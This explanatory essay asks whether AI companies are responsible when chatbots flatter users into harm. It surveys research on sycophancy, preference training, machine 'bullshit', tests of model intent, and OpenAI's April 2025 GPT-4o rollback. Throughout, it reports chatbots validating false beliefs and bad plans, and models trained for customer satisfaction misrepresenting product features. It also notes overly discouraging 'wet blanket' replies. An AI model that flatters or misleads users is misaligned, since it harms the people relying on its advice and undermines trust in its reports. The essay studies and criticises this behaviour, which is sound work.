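# Are AI companies responsible when chatbots flatter users into harm?

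## Flattering chatbots and the people who seek their approval

A chatbot is a program that replies to messages in ordinary language. The best-known ones, including OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini, run on large language models, which learn to continue text by training on huge amounts of it. People use them for homework, coding and personal advice. Nearly a third of US teenagers say they talk to an AI instead of a person for "serious conversations", and nearly half of American adults under 30 have asked one for relationship advice, according to surveys cited in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026).

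Chatbots tend to agree with, praise or validate users at the expense of accuracy or the users' interests, which researchers call sycophancy. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then one of the models behind ChatGPT, after users complained that it gushed over nearly any idea. The company also faces lawsuits. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) mentions cases involving reinforced delusions, a teenager's suicide and a murder-suicide, in which the plaintiffs allege that the chatbot's replies contributed to the harm. The chatbot could have misled these users without anyone intending it. Whether the lack of intent excuses the company depends on what it is accused of, and people who argue about these cases often have different accusations in mind.

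### What counts as sycophancy

In everyday English, a sycophant is someone who insincerely flatters the powerful for personal gain. AI researchers have mostly dropped the motive from the definition. *What Counts as AI Sycophancy?* (Ye, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026), a review of 70 papers on the subject, treats sycophancy as a pattern in a model's outputs because most experiments cannot observe intent. Calling a reply sycophantic therefore describes the reply and leaves open whether anyone intended it to flatter.

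A chatbot can agree with a user without flattering them, as when it calls a sound business plan sound. *From Preference Data to Personalization*, a study from Meta (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026), therefore counts only inappropriate agreement, which means validating a claim, a preference or a self-assessment when the context calls for correction, qualification or resistance. The validation can be indirect. In an example from Cheng and colleagues, a user writes "I think I did something wrong" and the chatbot replies "You did what's right for you", which flatters the user while contradicting their literal words.

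A chatbot can disagree with someone politely, for example by telling them courteously that the rent figure in their plan is off by half. In an experiment, Cheng and colleagues varied the warmth of a reply independently of whether it took the user's side. Taking the user's side changed how people judged their own conduct, but warmth made no significant difference.

Empathy is harder to separate from flattery. A reply can acknowledge that a person is frightened or hopeful without endorsing what the person plans to do, but in practice readers blur the two. *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026), which presents a questionnaire for rating how sycophantic a chatbot seems, reports a link between perceived sycophancy and perceived empathy. One component of sycophancy, excitement, was also associated with favourable impressions of the chatbot. Ye and colleagues surveyed 106 experts, 94.3% of whom agreed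 that sycophancy is a significant problem in current systems. The experts reliably recognised flattery and unwarranted praise as sycophantic, but they disagreed about whether softened feedback and avoided criticism, which fall roughly between comforting someone and keeping quiet about a problem, were sycophantic too.

Plain error is easier to distinguish from sycophancy because there is a test for it. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) excludes failures of competence, meaning mistakes a model makes even when the user hasn't hinted at an opinion. The test is to ask a chatbot a neutral question, then ask it again with a mistaken belief attached ("I think the answer is X"). A model that gets the neutral question right and then adopts the user's mistake is being sycophantic, while one that gets both wrong may be making a plain error.

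### People who come for approval

A validation-seeking user is someone who turns to a chatbot mainly for approval of a belief, plan or feeling. The term describes behaviour and is not a diagnosis. Many people do this on a bad evening without being harmed.

Two invented cases will make the later arguments easier to compare. In the first, a woman asks a chatbot every night whether her plan for a small business is good, and it always replies that the plan is brilliant. She leaves her job, puts her savings into the business and loses them. The second case is the same, down to the wording of the chatbot's replies, except that she is in an untreated manic episode and has said so in the chat. A manic episode is a period of abnormally high mood and energy in which people often take risks they would otherwise avoid.

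Calling a plan to resign "brilliant" has little effect on a user who will show it to an accountant in the morning, or who asked for fun and doesn't intend to resign. The praise has more effect when the plan is bad, the user's salary depends on the answer, and no one else gets a say. Mania makes this worse because it can weaken the doubts that would otherwise lead someone to discount the praise. A company cannot learn most of these facts from a single message, but in the version where the user is manic, the message includes the most important one.

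There is also evidence that chatbots disagree least with users who seem least open to disagreement. Bhattacharjee and colleagues wrote 3,298 messages designed to elicit agreement with a claim that was false, disputed or impossible to verify, and varied how open the imaginary user seemed to contradiction. On average, the 14 models tested agreed inappropriately 14.0% of the time when the user seemed open to contradiction and 34.2% of the time when the user did not.

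Asking every night may also matter, because many chatbots keep notes on a user or draw on earlier conversations. MIT EECS's *Personalization features can make LLMs more agreeable* describes a study of five models. Conversation history made four of them more agreeable, and a condensed user profile in the model's memory had the greatest effect. Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that placing a one-paragraph user profile just before the question raised inappropriate agreement in all 14 models they tested. The average increase was about 7 percentage points, ranging from 0.3 for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. The profiles were synthetic and the test was a stress test, so these are not rates for real customers. But the results suggest that the woman's thirtieth conversation could be more flattering than her first, even if she types the same question.

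### How preference training produces flattery

Developers first pre-train a chatbot's model to predict text. Instruction tuning, also called supervised fine-tuning, then trains it to imitate example answers to requests. Finally, preference training adjusts the model towards replies that people, or a model imitating their judgements, rate higher. *Ask ChatGPT* (Wang and Kantarcioglu, 2025) explains the common version for lay readers. Developers use human ratings to train a second model to score replies, then use those scores to train the chatbot.

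Researchers suspected this last stage early on. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023), Mrinank Sharma and colleagues documented sycophancy in five assistants. They also found that raters were more likely to prefer a reply that matched the user's beliefs when truthfulness and other qualities were held constant.

A small calculation shows how a slight preference can become a strong habit. All the numbers in it are invented. Suppose the woman's question has only two possible replies: F, which flatters, and C, which is candid about a hole in the plan. Shown both, raters pick F 55 times in 100. The usual way to turn such choices into scores is the Bradley-Terry model, which assigns each reply a reward, written r(F) and r(C), and assumes that the odds of raters choosing F over C depend only on the difference between the two:

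r(F) − r(C) = ln(0.55 / 0.45) ≈ 0.20

Here ln is the natural logarithm. The developer then tunes the chatbot to earn high rewards without straying too far from its earlier behaviour. The ideal solution to that problem has a known form:

p(y) ∝ p0(y) · exp(r(y) / β)

In this formula y stands for a reply, p0(y) is the probability that the model gives it before tuning, and p(y) is the probability afterwards. The sign ∝ means "is proportional to", and exp is the exponential function. The number β sets the price of straying: the smaller it is, the harder the training pushes towards high rewards. (Shapira and colleagues use β for the reciprocal, so 0.05 here is 20 in their notation.)

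If the model starts at even odds between F and C and β is 0.05, tuning multiplies the odds of flattery by exp(0.20 / 0.05), or about 55. At odds of 55 to 1, the chatbot flatters about 98% of the time, even though the raters were almost evenly split.

No one in the example chose flattery. The raters picked whichever reply they liked slightly better, and the engineers applied a standard method to the ratings. But the engineers did choose β, which strongly affects how often the tuned model flatters. At β = 1 it would flatter 55% of the time, exactly as often as the raters preferred flattery, and at β = 0.1 it would do so 88% of the time. The rate before tuning also matters. A model that flattered only 1% of the time before tuning would end at about 36% with β = 0.05. Shapira and colleagues prove more generally that training has very little to amplify when the original model is already confident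 of its answer whatever the user believes.

The figure of 55 in 100 is roughly realistic as an overall average. Bhattacharjee and colleagues graded replies in three collections of human ratings. Leaving aside pairs that were equally agreeable, their figures imply that raters chose the more agreeable reply about 59% of the time in HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena, and about 52% in Community Alignment. Much of that preference was for agreement with claims that deserved it. On false claims about morals or relationships, agreeable replies had a clear advantage in Chatbot Arena, where members of the public vote for the answer they like, but a slight disadvantage in Community Alignment, which samples raters across five countries to study differing values. The size of the bias therefore depends partly on which people a developer asks and how it asks them.

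Selecting replies that score highly with a reward model can also reduce sycophancy. Shapira and colleagues scored replies to users who had stated a mistaken belief, and found that publicly available reward models favoured agreement over correction on roughly 30 to 40% of the prompts. Selecting the highest-scoring replies increased sycophancy on those prompts and reduced it on the others. The invented example represents the minority of cases, in which selection increases sycophancy.

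Training a chatbot to be supportive can also make it more flattering, even without human raters. Bhattacharjee and colleagues asked a language model to write grading rules for qualities such as supportiveness and social harmony, without mentioning sycophancy. One set of rules rewarded replies that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong". They trained a small model on 20 such sets of rules and, for comparison, on 20 sets that favoured the opposite quality. Inappropriate agreement averaged 39.9% under the original sets and 36.9% under the opposing ones. The gap is modest, and the researchers had picked qualities likely to produce one, but it appeared for all 20.

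The most serious challenge to this account comes from Yang and colleagues, who tested three openly documented models after each stage of training. Before preference training, the models' sycophancy scores were already at least 92% of what they were afterward. Preference training raised the score in only four of nine comparisons, by 4.2 points on average. Yang and colleagues point instead to pre-training and to the example answers used in instruction tuning. The models were small, with 3 to 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), and the result may not apply to commercial chatbots. Many of the example answers also came from larger models that had gone through preference training, so preference training may still have caused some of the flattery indirectly.

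Even so, the finding weakens a company's convenient defence that it gave people what they asked for. That defence depends on flattery coming only from what the public likes, but developers select the example answers themselves.

### How sycophantic current models are

The widest recent comparison is again that of Bhattacharjee and colleagues, from October 2026. With no personal information added, the 14 models agreed inappropriately with between 0.18% and 47.88% of the test messages. The newest models were from the generation of GPT-5.2, Claude 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, which their makers have since replaced. The messages were designed to provoke sycophancy, so the figures don't measure how often everyday replies flatter. But the worst model failed more than 250 times as often as the best on the same test with the same grader, so heavy sycophancy was evidently avoidable.

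Older models did badly on personal questions. Cheng and colleagues tested 11 models, mostly from the GPT-4o period, and found that they affirmed users' actions 49% more often than human respondents did. They also tested the models on posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly, using only cases where the community had decided that the poster was in the wrong. The models sided with the poster in 51% of these cases.

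The evidence on whether chatbots have become less sycophantic since then is mixed. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) describes 56 conversations of 20 turns each, in which ChatGPT-5 was less sycophantic than ChatGPT-4o when the researchers used the ordinary chat interface. Anthropic reports that Claude Sonnet 5 is markedly less sycophantic than Claude Sonnet 4.6, but gives slightly more of what it calls "wet blanket" responses, which are excessively discouraging, dismissive or moralising. However, Vladimir Gubailovsky (2026) reports in the Russian outlet TechInsider that Owen Queen and a colleague at Stanford repeated tests of 50 known quirks on 20 models released between mid-2024 and late 2026. Almost half the quirks had practically vanished, but three, including sycophancy, had grown stronger.

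These results may not conflict, since the tests measure different things. Ye and colleagues note that Gemini is the most sycophantic model on SycEval, which tests whether a model abandons correct answers under pressure, and the least sycophantic on ELEPHANT, which looks at personal advice. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* also found large differences between the chat interface that customers use and the programming interface that researchers normally test. A company's claim of "less sycophancy" may therefore be true of its own test without being true of the conversation the woman is having.

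### Four questions about the same conversation

Four questions tend to run together when people discuss a case like hers.

The model's replies helped give her a false belief about her plan. Whether the model deceived her depends on whether deception requires intent, and on whether a language model can have intent.

Whether the company did wrong is a moral question about what its people knew, what they chose to reward, and what they could reasonably have changed.

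Whether the company is legally liable depends on which claim she brings. Negligence means causing harm by failing to take the care a reasonable person or company would take, and it doesn't require intent. A negligence claim also requires a duty of care, which is a legal obligation to take reasonable care to avoid harming certain people. Strict product liability makes a manufacturer liable for harm caused by a defective product, even if the manufacturer was careful.

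Even if the company could not have foreseen her loss, it has learned something from it and now has to decide what to do, because its chatbot is still talking to other people with business plans.

Answering one of these questions doesn't settle the others. A company may be strictly liable for a defect it tried hard to prevent, or may escape liability despite being careless because she cannot prove that the chatbot's praise, rather than her own enthusiasm, made her resign. A court could also find that the company owes her nothing even though its engineers have good reason to change the product. The manic version changes only some of the answers. The replies are the same, so they are no more false than before. But she has told the chatbot about her condition, which bears on what a reasonable company would have had its product do next, and the condition itself bears on how freely she decided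 to resign.

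## Whether a model can deceive someone without intending to

If the woman with the business plan accuses the company of deceiving her, it has a short defence available:

1. Deceiving someone requires intending to mislead them.
2. The model had no such intention.
3. So the model did not deceive her.
4. So nobody wronged her.

Philosophers disagree about whether deception requires intent, and researchers have begun to test whether models have anything that counts as intent. Even if deception does require intent and models have none, it doesn't follow that nobody wronged the user.

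### Definitions of lying and deceiving

On the most widely accepted definition, to lie is to tell another person something you believe is false, intending them to believe it. As James Mahon explains in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008), deceiving doesn't require a false statement, or any statement, since someone can deceive a thief by packing a suitcase as if for a holiday. But it does require that someone ends up with a false belief, whereas a lie can fail to convince anyone. Traditionally, to deceive is to intentionally cause someone to hold a false belief that you know or believe to be false.

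That makes the company's first premise true by definition, but some philosophers reject the definition. In one of Mahon's examples, Steffi tells Paul about a talk on "Lewis and the Christians". She means the philosopher David Lewis, but Paul thinks she means C. S. Lewis. These philosophers hold that Steffi has deceived Paul by accident. Many others reply that she has only misled him, since "mislead" covers both deliberate and accidental cases. The company gains little if the others are right, because the choice of verb will matter little to a customer who has lost her savings.

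Even philosophers who think deception requires intention have loosened the rest of the definition. Suppose Michael has no idea whether a bridge is safe but convinces Gertrude that it is, and the bridge is in fact dangerous. Michael didn't believe the bridge was dangerous, so the traditional definition doesn't count him as a deceiver. An amended version does, because he intentionally gave Gertrude a false belief that he did not hold himself. Another amendment covers keeping someone in a false belief they would otherwise have given up. This amendment is often needed to cover flattery, because users who seek validation tend to hold the belief already, like the woman who liked her plan before she opened the chat.

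Park, Goldstein and colleagues (2023), in *AI Deception*, define deception as systematically producing false beliefs in others as a means to some outcome other than the truth. A system meets this definition if it regularly behaves in ways that tend to create false beliefs, and does so because its training optimised it for another outcome, such as winning a game or pleasing a user. It needs no beliefs or goals of its own. This is functional deception, and Park and colleagues list sycophancy as a form of it.

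Biologists similarly say that a moth with eye-shaped spots on its wings can fool a bird without intending to. *When Do Large Language Models Exhibit Unsolicited Deception?* (2025) adopts a functional account of deception from animal-behaviour research because researchers don't yet know whether it is useful to attribute intentions to language models. A later survey, also called *AI Deception* (2025), bases its formal definition on animal signalling theory.

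Shkolnikov (2026), in *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, accepts that such definitions help classify risks but finds them too coarse to explain why a system produced a misleading output. A machine could toss one coin to determine whether it will trade on inside information and another to determine whether it will tell the user. A quarter of the time, its output would state that it will trade and won't tell the user. That looks like a plan to deceive, but nothing in the machine favours concealment.

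The coin machine example shows the risk of judging from a single output. It is a weaker objection to Park and colleagues' definition, which requires a regular pattern and a reward behind it. Another of Shkolnikov's comparisons, a person reading a misleading script aloud, fits flattery better. The reader may deceive the listener, but the strategy came from the script. A model that learned to flatter in training is in a similar position to the reader, so anyone looking for the intention has to look at the people who trained the model. What the company intended is a separate question.

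### Indifference to truth

The philosopher Harry Frankfurt used the word "bullshit" for speech produced without regard for whether it is true, which falls between lying and honest error. In a passage quoted in Language Log's *ChatGPT is bullshit*, he explains that a liar misrepresents the facts or his beliefs about them. A bullshitter may do neither, but he always tries to hide "his enterprise", meaning what he is up to.

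Frankfurt's bullshitter intends to pass for someone who is trying to inform. Michael Townsen Hicks, James Humphries and Joe Slater, who applied the idea to language models in 2024, therefore distinguish two kinds of bullshit. "Hard" bullshit includes an attempt to mislead the audience about the speaker's purpose, while "soft" bullshit is only indifference to the truth. They say in their abstract, available on the legal research site LLRX, that language models clearly meet at least one of the two definitions. Soft bullshit is the easier charge to make because it requires no intention.

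Bullshit can also be true. If the woman's plan had been excellent, a chatbot that calls every plan brilliant would have been right about hers, but its praise would still have been no evidence that the plan was good.

Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Bullshit*, turned the idea into a number. They ask a model a multiple-choice question to estimate p, the probability it assigns to a statement, and then record y, which is 1 if the model asserts the statement to a user and 0 if it denies it. The Bullshit Index is

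BI = 1 − |r(p, y)|

where r is the correlation between the two. Take four statements to which a model assigns probabilities of 0.9, 0.8, 0.2 and 0.1. If it asserts the two likely ones and denies the others, r is about 0.99 and the index is 0.01. If it asserts the first and last and denies the middle two, r is 0 and the index is 1. If it denies the likely ones and asserts the unlikely ones, r is about −0.99 and the index is 0.01 again. A consistent liar scores the same as an honest speaker, since both have to keep track of the truth. For a chatbot that asserts everything, like the one in the woman's case, the index has no value, because there are no denials to compare with the assertions.

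In their main experiment, the model acted as a shop assistant. A customer saw three products and their prices and asked about a feature, such as whether a television had an OLED screen. In the model's instructions, the researchers said that the cheapest product had the feature, said that it lacked the feature, or left this out. They compared two small models, Llama-2-7b and Llama-3-8b, before and after preference training that rewarded immediate customer satisfaction.

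| Llama-3-8b claimed the product had the feature when | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| its information said so | 87.5% | 97.8% |
| its information was silent | 20.9% | 84.5% |
| its information said the opposite | 11.8% | 67.9% |

Llama-2-7b changed in much the same way. Its Bullshit Index rose by 0.285, and the share of its replies with a perfect satisfaction rating climbed above 80%. Liang and colleagues conclude that the models had become less committed to reporting the truth, but not much more confused about it. Training also made the models palter, or mislead people with true statements, more often. The researchers estimate that each instance did nearly twice as much damage to the customer's purchase as before.

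These results fit a charge of indifference better than one of lying, because a liar's index would have stayed low. But both models are small and old, and they were answering questions about product features. "Belief" here also means only the probability on the first token of a multiple-choice answer, which is a limited measure of what people normally mean by the word.

### How to test a model for intention

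*The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) defines intention without requiring access to an agent's thoughts. By this definition, an agent intended an outcome if some other action would have been just as good for the agent, had the outcome been guaranteed under that action too. Suppose Alice waters her plants so that they grow. If they were certain to grow anyway, she would be just as happy not to water them, so she intended their growth.

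The same test separates aims from side effects. Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money, knowing that the fire will also destroy Alice's car. He intends to get the money, because he wouldn't set the fire if he were going to get the money anyway. But he would still set it if something else were going to destroy the car, so he doesn't intend to destroy the car.

Applied to flattery, the test gives different results for pleasing someone and for giving them a false belief. In an invented example, a chatbot acts as if it scores 1 for a pleased user and 0 otherwise. It represents praise as pleasing the user 90% of the time and candour as pleasing her 60% of the time, so it praises her. If candour were guaranteed to please her just as often, it would be as good as praise, so by this test the chatbot intended to please her.

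In the next case, the only guarantee is that she will still believe in her plan after a candid reply. If the chatbot represents her pleasure as coming from that belief, the rate of candid replies rises from 60% to 90%, and the false belief was intended as a means of pleasing her. If it represents her as enjoying the compliment whatever she believes about the plan, the rate stays at 60%, and the false belief was a side effect, like the loss of Alice's car. A flatterer can therefore intend to please without intending to deceive, and would then not be deceiving anyone under the traditional definition, which requires that intention.

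Ward and colleagues ran a behavioural test of intention on GPT-4. They changed the prompt so that an outcome was already secured, then checked whether the reply changed. When a user who feared a heart attack asked about taking aspirin, GPT-4 urged them to call for emergency help. When the user added that an ambulance was on its way, GPT-4 discussed the aspirin. By this test, GPT-4 had intended to get the user to seek help.

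In another case, GPT-4 translated instructions for making an explosive, but refused when the user added that they already knew how to make it. The added sentence may have alerted the model to what the text was, or changed how it weighed being helpful against avoiding harm. A naive reading of the test would instead imply that GPT-4 had intended to teach the user to make explosives. Changing a prompt to secure an outcome can change other things too, and the behavioural test is only guaranteed to match the underlying definition for an agent that always adapts optimally.

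In *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026) ran the closest thing to this test for sycophancy. They gave two OpenAI models and two Anthropic models factual multiple-choice questions, along with a user's mistaken answer. They told the models either that the user would see the reply and might respond, or that only an independent grader would see it. The models deferred to the user about as much in both conditions, though they should have deferred less in the second if they were doing it to win approval.

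The models followed false claims from experts and reference works more often than false claims from the user, and when a more trustworthy source contradicted the user, they more often sided with the source. On this account, factual sycophancy is a mistake in weighing evidence, in which the model gives too much weight to someone's unsupported claim.

This supports the company's second premise, but only partly. Both conditions told the model that only factual correctness would count, which may have reduced any approval-seeking. The questions also had right answers, and when the same researchers looked for a mechanism shared by factual sycophancy and overly positive feedback on a user's work, which is what the woman received, they found no consistent evidence of one. A habit that training rewarded because it pleased people could also persist when nobody is there to please. The model would then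 flatter because of past approval, without presently aiming to win any.

### What models represent when they agree

A model may register that the user is wrong even if it shows no audience effect. *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* (Pandey, 2026) looked for this inside twelve openly available models and focused on attention heads, the components that move information between positions in the text. Pandey ranked the heads by how strongly they responded when a model judged an isolated statement false, and again when a user pressed a false belief on it. Depending on the model, between 40% and 87% of the top heads were the same in both rankings.

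In one small model, Gemma-2-2B, switching off the shared heads raised sycophantic agreement from 28% to 81%, while accuracy on isolated facts barely changed, from 69% to 70%. The heads seem to help the model avoid agreeing with a mistaken user, and Pandey concludes that when these models agree with a user's error, they have still detected it. The same heads also mattered when a prompt instructed the model to lie. But Pandey uses "lying" in a strictly mechanical sense, to refer to an internal signal that separates true assertions from false ones, and makes no claim about knowledge or intent.

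Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing*, tested models on sums and simple facts that the models got right when asked neutrally, and found a related distinction. Agreeing with a correct user and agreeing with a mistaken one looked almost identical in the models' early layers but separated in deeper ones, even though the visible reply ("yes, you're right") could be the same. The paper leaves open how this relates to deception.

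Some researchers would require more before calling this deception. *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025) holds that a deceiver must mislead another agent while privately maintaining an accurate representation of the facts. Pandey's signal is some evidence that the second requirement is met. But it also fits Shapira and colleagues' account, in which the model gives the user's claim too much weight. Someone who remembers that the capital of Australia is Canberra may still give way when a confident friend insists it is Sydney. That person still has the memory but has been too easily persuaded, which isn't the same as lying to the friend.

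The way experiments label their data can blur this difference. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) asks a model a science question, then asks again with a note that the user has, for example, a mathematics PhD from Berkeley and favours another answer. If the model switches to the user's answer, the dataset labels the response "sycophantic lying". But deferring to a mathematician about mathematics is often sensible, and the switch alone can't show whether the model revised its answer or merely said what the user favoured.

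A model may also have no single settled belief. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) points out that changing the context easily changes what a model appears to believe, and that models readily take a description of a situation as a cue to play a role. In *BrokenMath* (2025), models often tried to prove the false mathematical statements they were given. When asked to prove the opposite, the small model Qwen3-4B tried to do so in 97.7% of cases. It seemed to be following the prompt more than defending or hiding a belief.

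The evidence is thinnest for the kind of flattery the woman received. A model may have stored a fact about Australia's capital, but it has none about whether her business will succeed. When Pandey's models agreed with opinions on contested questions, they used many of the same heads but produced a signal unrelated to the one for factual error. Vennemeyer and colleagues found that praise and agreement had separate internal directions, and that they could turn either up or down with little effect on the other.

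Models also differ in how they represent sycophancy internally. *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs* (Baez, Karny and Pataranutaporn, 2026) reports that a detector trained on cases where Gemma-3-12B gave way on facts worked nearly as well when it gave way on opinions. In Llama-3.1-8B, the detector did much worse on opinions. The wording of a reply is also a poor guide to what produced it. *Gotta Catch them all* (Jain, Yost and Abdullah, 2026) compares three proposed modes of sycophancy that were hard to tell apart from the text but perfectly separable inside the model. Evidence that one model registers an error about a capital city therefore can't establish that another model registered the shortfall in her budget.

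### The business plan under each definition

The verdict on the woman's chatbot depends heavily on the definition.

| Charge | What it requires | Verdict on "your plan is brilliant" |
|---|---|---|
| Lying | Stating what one believes false, so that the listener will believe it | Unproven: no evidence that the model represented the plan as bad |
| Traditional deception | Intentionally causing a false belief that one thinks false | Unproven, for the same reason; without the amendment, keeping her in a belief she already had wouldn't count |
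| Deception as in the bridge case | Intentionally causing a false belief that one doesn't hold | Depends on whether the model aimed at her belief or only at pleasing her |
| Functional deception | Regularly producing false beliefs because training rewarded it | Yes, if the praise reflects a pattern that preference training rewarded |
| Soft bullshit | Indifference to truth | Yes, if it would have praised a bad plan and a good one alike |
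| Hard bullshit | Indifference, plus an attempt to hide one's purpose | Unproven |

These verdicts don't automatically change in the version where she is manic, because they depend on how the reply relates to the truth and on what, if anything, the model was aiming at.

### Wronging someone without deceiving them

A pharmacist who hands over the wrong tablets without reading the label has wronged the customer, even though the pharmacist sincerely thought they were the right ones. A friend who promises to read your contract closely, skims it, and honestly reports that it looks fine has let you down even if the contract turns out to be harmless, because the friend promised to be careful and wasn't. Neither deceived anyone. Bob didn't intend to destroy Alice's car either, but he knew the fire would destroy it, and telling her that it was only a side effect wouldn't excuse him.

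The company's argument also changes subject in its fourth line, where it moves from premises about the model to a conclusion about everybody. Perhaps a language model, like a faulty ladder, isn't the kind of thing that can wrong anyone. Even so, the people who trained, tested and released the model still have to answer for their own conduct.

None of this proves that anyone wronged the woman. People suffer losses through bad luck, and a careful adviser can praise a plan that fails. She can complain of carelessness only if somebody owed her care, and of broken trust only if somebody gave her reason to rely on the chatbot's judgement. A company that sells a chatbot as a source of advice is in a weaker position here than one that sells a game. The model's lack of intent doesn't settle either question, because both depend on the company's conduct and her situation.

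### Why intent still matters

Intent can still make a wrong worse. Suppose a business rival who wanted the woman to fail had told her every night that her plan was brilliant. Her loss would be the same, but most people would blame the rival more than a careless friend who used the same words, because the rival tried to trick her into harming herself. A company that only failed to notice its chatbot's habit can fairly object to being blamed as much as the rival.

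Whether a model intends to deceive also affects how far to trust it elsewhere. A model that flatters from habit will probably do so in predictable situations, and users can learn to discount the flattery. A model that misleads people in pursuit of a goal may try another method when a developer blocks the first, including during a safety test. Shkolnikov notes that if models are deceitful, safeguards must protect against the models' own objectives as well as against people who misuse them.

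The remedy also depends on the mechanism. If a model registers an error and agrees anyway, as Pandey argues, developers could monitor that internal signal and intervene when the reply contradicts it. If the model instead gives users' claims too much weight, suppressing agreement can also lead it to reject correct answers. Shapira and colleagues found that Claude Opus 5 adopted a user's suggested answer 21% of the time, compared with 78% for Claude Sonnet 5. But Opus 5 also adopted answers from more credible sources only 27% of the time, compared with 98% for Sonnet 5. Those answers included some that were right where the model had been wrong. Prompts warning the models against sycophancy lowered both rates.

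When a model praises a flawed business plan, there may be no signal of falsehood for a developer to monitor. The developer would have to train the model to look for gaps in the budget and mention them, whether or not the earlier praise was a lie.

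## What the company intended and what it knew

Someone at the company decides whether a model learns to look for gaps in a budget. The people who train the model have intentions in the ordinary sense, whether or not the model does. They also leave emails, test results and meeting notes, so outsiders have a fair chance of finding out what they were thinking.

### Four degrees of fault

Lawyers treat the question of whether someone meant to cause harm as a matter of degree. The Model Penal Code, a template that many American states used to rewrite their criminal laws, ranks four states of mind from most to least blameworthy. The chatbot examples here are invented.

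| State of mind | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Wanting the result | A company that also sells business loans trains its chatbot to praise weak plans, so that more people will borrow |
| Knowledge | Being practically certain of the result, without necessarily wanting it | In trials, a new version talks dozens of people into quitting their jobs over weak plans, and the company releases it because users like it |
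| Recklessness | Being aware of a substantial and unjustifiable risk and taking it anyway | A tester reports that the new version urged a manic user to resign, and the manager who reads the report releases it without further tests |
| Negligence | Failing to notice a risk that a reasonable company would have noticed | Nobody checks how the chatbot responds to weak plans |

Civil courts use a similar ranking when people sue over harm, with strict liability, which requires no fault at all, at the bottom.

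A company can have a different state of mind about each result of its actions. In a single release, it may intend to please its customers, ignore a risk that the chatbot will flatter them, and never consider whether flattery could ruin anyone.

Whether a company was reckless or negligent depends on whether anyone noticed the risk. A company that tests for flattery, finds some and releases the model anyway therefore looks worse than one that never tests, which gives companies a reason not to test. Courts partly correct this by often treating people who deliberately avoid finding something out as if they had known it, but a company that never thought to look is still only negligent.

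### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI gave its account of the update in two posts, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (29 April 2025) and the longer *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2 May). In preference training, the company combines reward signals that score, among other things, whether a reply is correct, helpful and safe, whether users like it, and whether it follows the Model Spec (OpenAI's published rules for how its models should behave).

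The April update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone, including better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. One change added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. In an early assessment, OpenAI said the changes together had weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check".

A variation on the earlier calculation shows how that can happen. Suppose the primary signal scores a candid reply 0.3 higher than a flattering one, while the thumbs signal scores the flattering reply 0.5 higher. These numbers are invented too. If the primary signal has a weight of 0.8 and the thumbs signal 0.2, the flattering reply's net advantage is

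0.2 × 0.5 − 0.8 × 0.3 = −0.14

A model that starts at even odds, tuned with β = 0.05, will then flatter about 6% of the time. If the weights become 0.6 and 0.4, the advantage is

0.4 × 0.5 − 0.6 × 0.3 = +0.02

and the model will flatter about 60% of the time. An engineer who made this change would have intended to give users' opinions more weight, and the result might come as a shock. A test for flattery would have revealed it before release.

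OpenAI had no such test in its release process. Its offline evaluations, which run a model on fixed sets of questions, generally looked good. In A/B tests, the small number of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. The safety tests that could block a launch dealt mostly with direct harm by malicious users. The company was researching emotional reliance and models that mirror their users, but hadn't made this work part of its checks before release. Some expert testers, who chatted with the model to judge how it came across, said that it "felt" slightly off.

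The company then had to choose between the testers' impressions and the numbers. It launched the update because users in the trial had responded well.

OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday it knew that the model was not behaving as it should. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the instructions that accompany every conversation, to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring an earlier version, which took about 24 hours. In its first post about the episode, OpenAI said that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. In the second, it called the launch "the wrong call" and acknowledged that the problem went beyond flattery to "validating doubts, fueling anger, urging impulsive actions".

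Employees gave the New York Times a less favorable account. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) drew on interviews with more than 40 current and former staff. Four of them said users in the trial had been more likely to come back to the new version every day. A member of the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone said the team had found the new version off because it was too eager to keep conversations going and validated users in over-the-top language. Three employees said the team had set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy.

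That is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's statement that its hands-on testing hadn't explicitly flagged sycophancy. Both could be true if the Slack discussion was never included in the formal test results. But a manager learns much less from a tester who says "this feels off" than from one who says "this flatters people".

After the release, a user mockingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and ChatGPT replied that it "has potential". The late-March version that OpenAI restored also had this problem. Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, had publicly complained that "the last couple of" updates were too sycophantic, and Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the restored version was one of them. OpenAI kept it to avoid losing gains in maths, science and coding.

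### How much fault the update involved

OpenAI wanted users to like the replies, as any business wants customers to like its product, but nothing in either account suggests that it wanted ChatGPT to flatter them. Its Model Spec explicitly discouraged sycophancy. The company withdrew the update within days, though this followed loud complaints, and the version it restored was also sycophantic, but less so.

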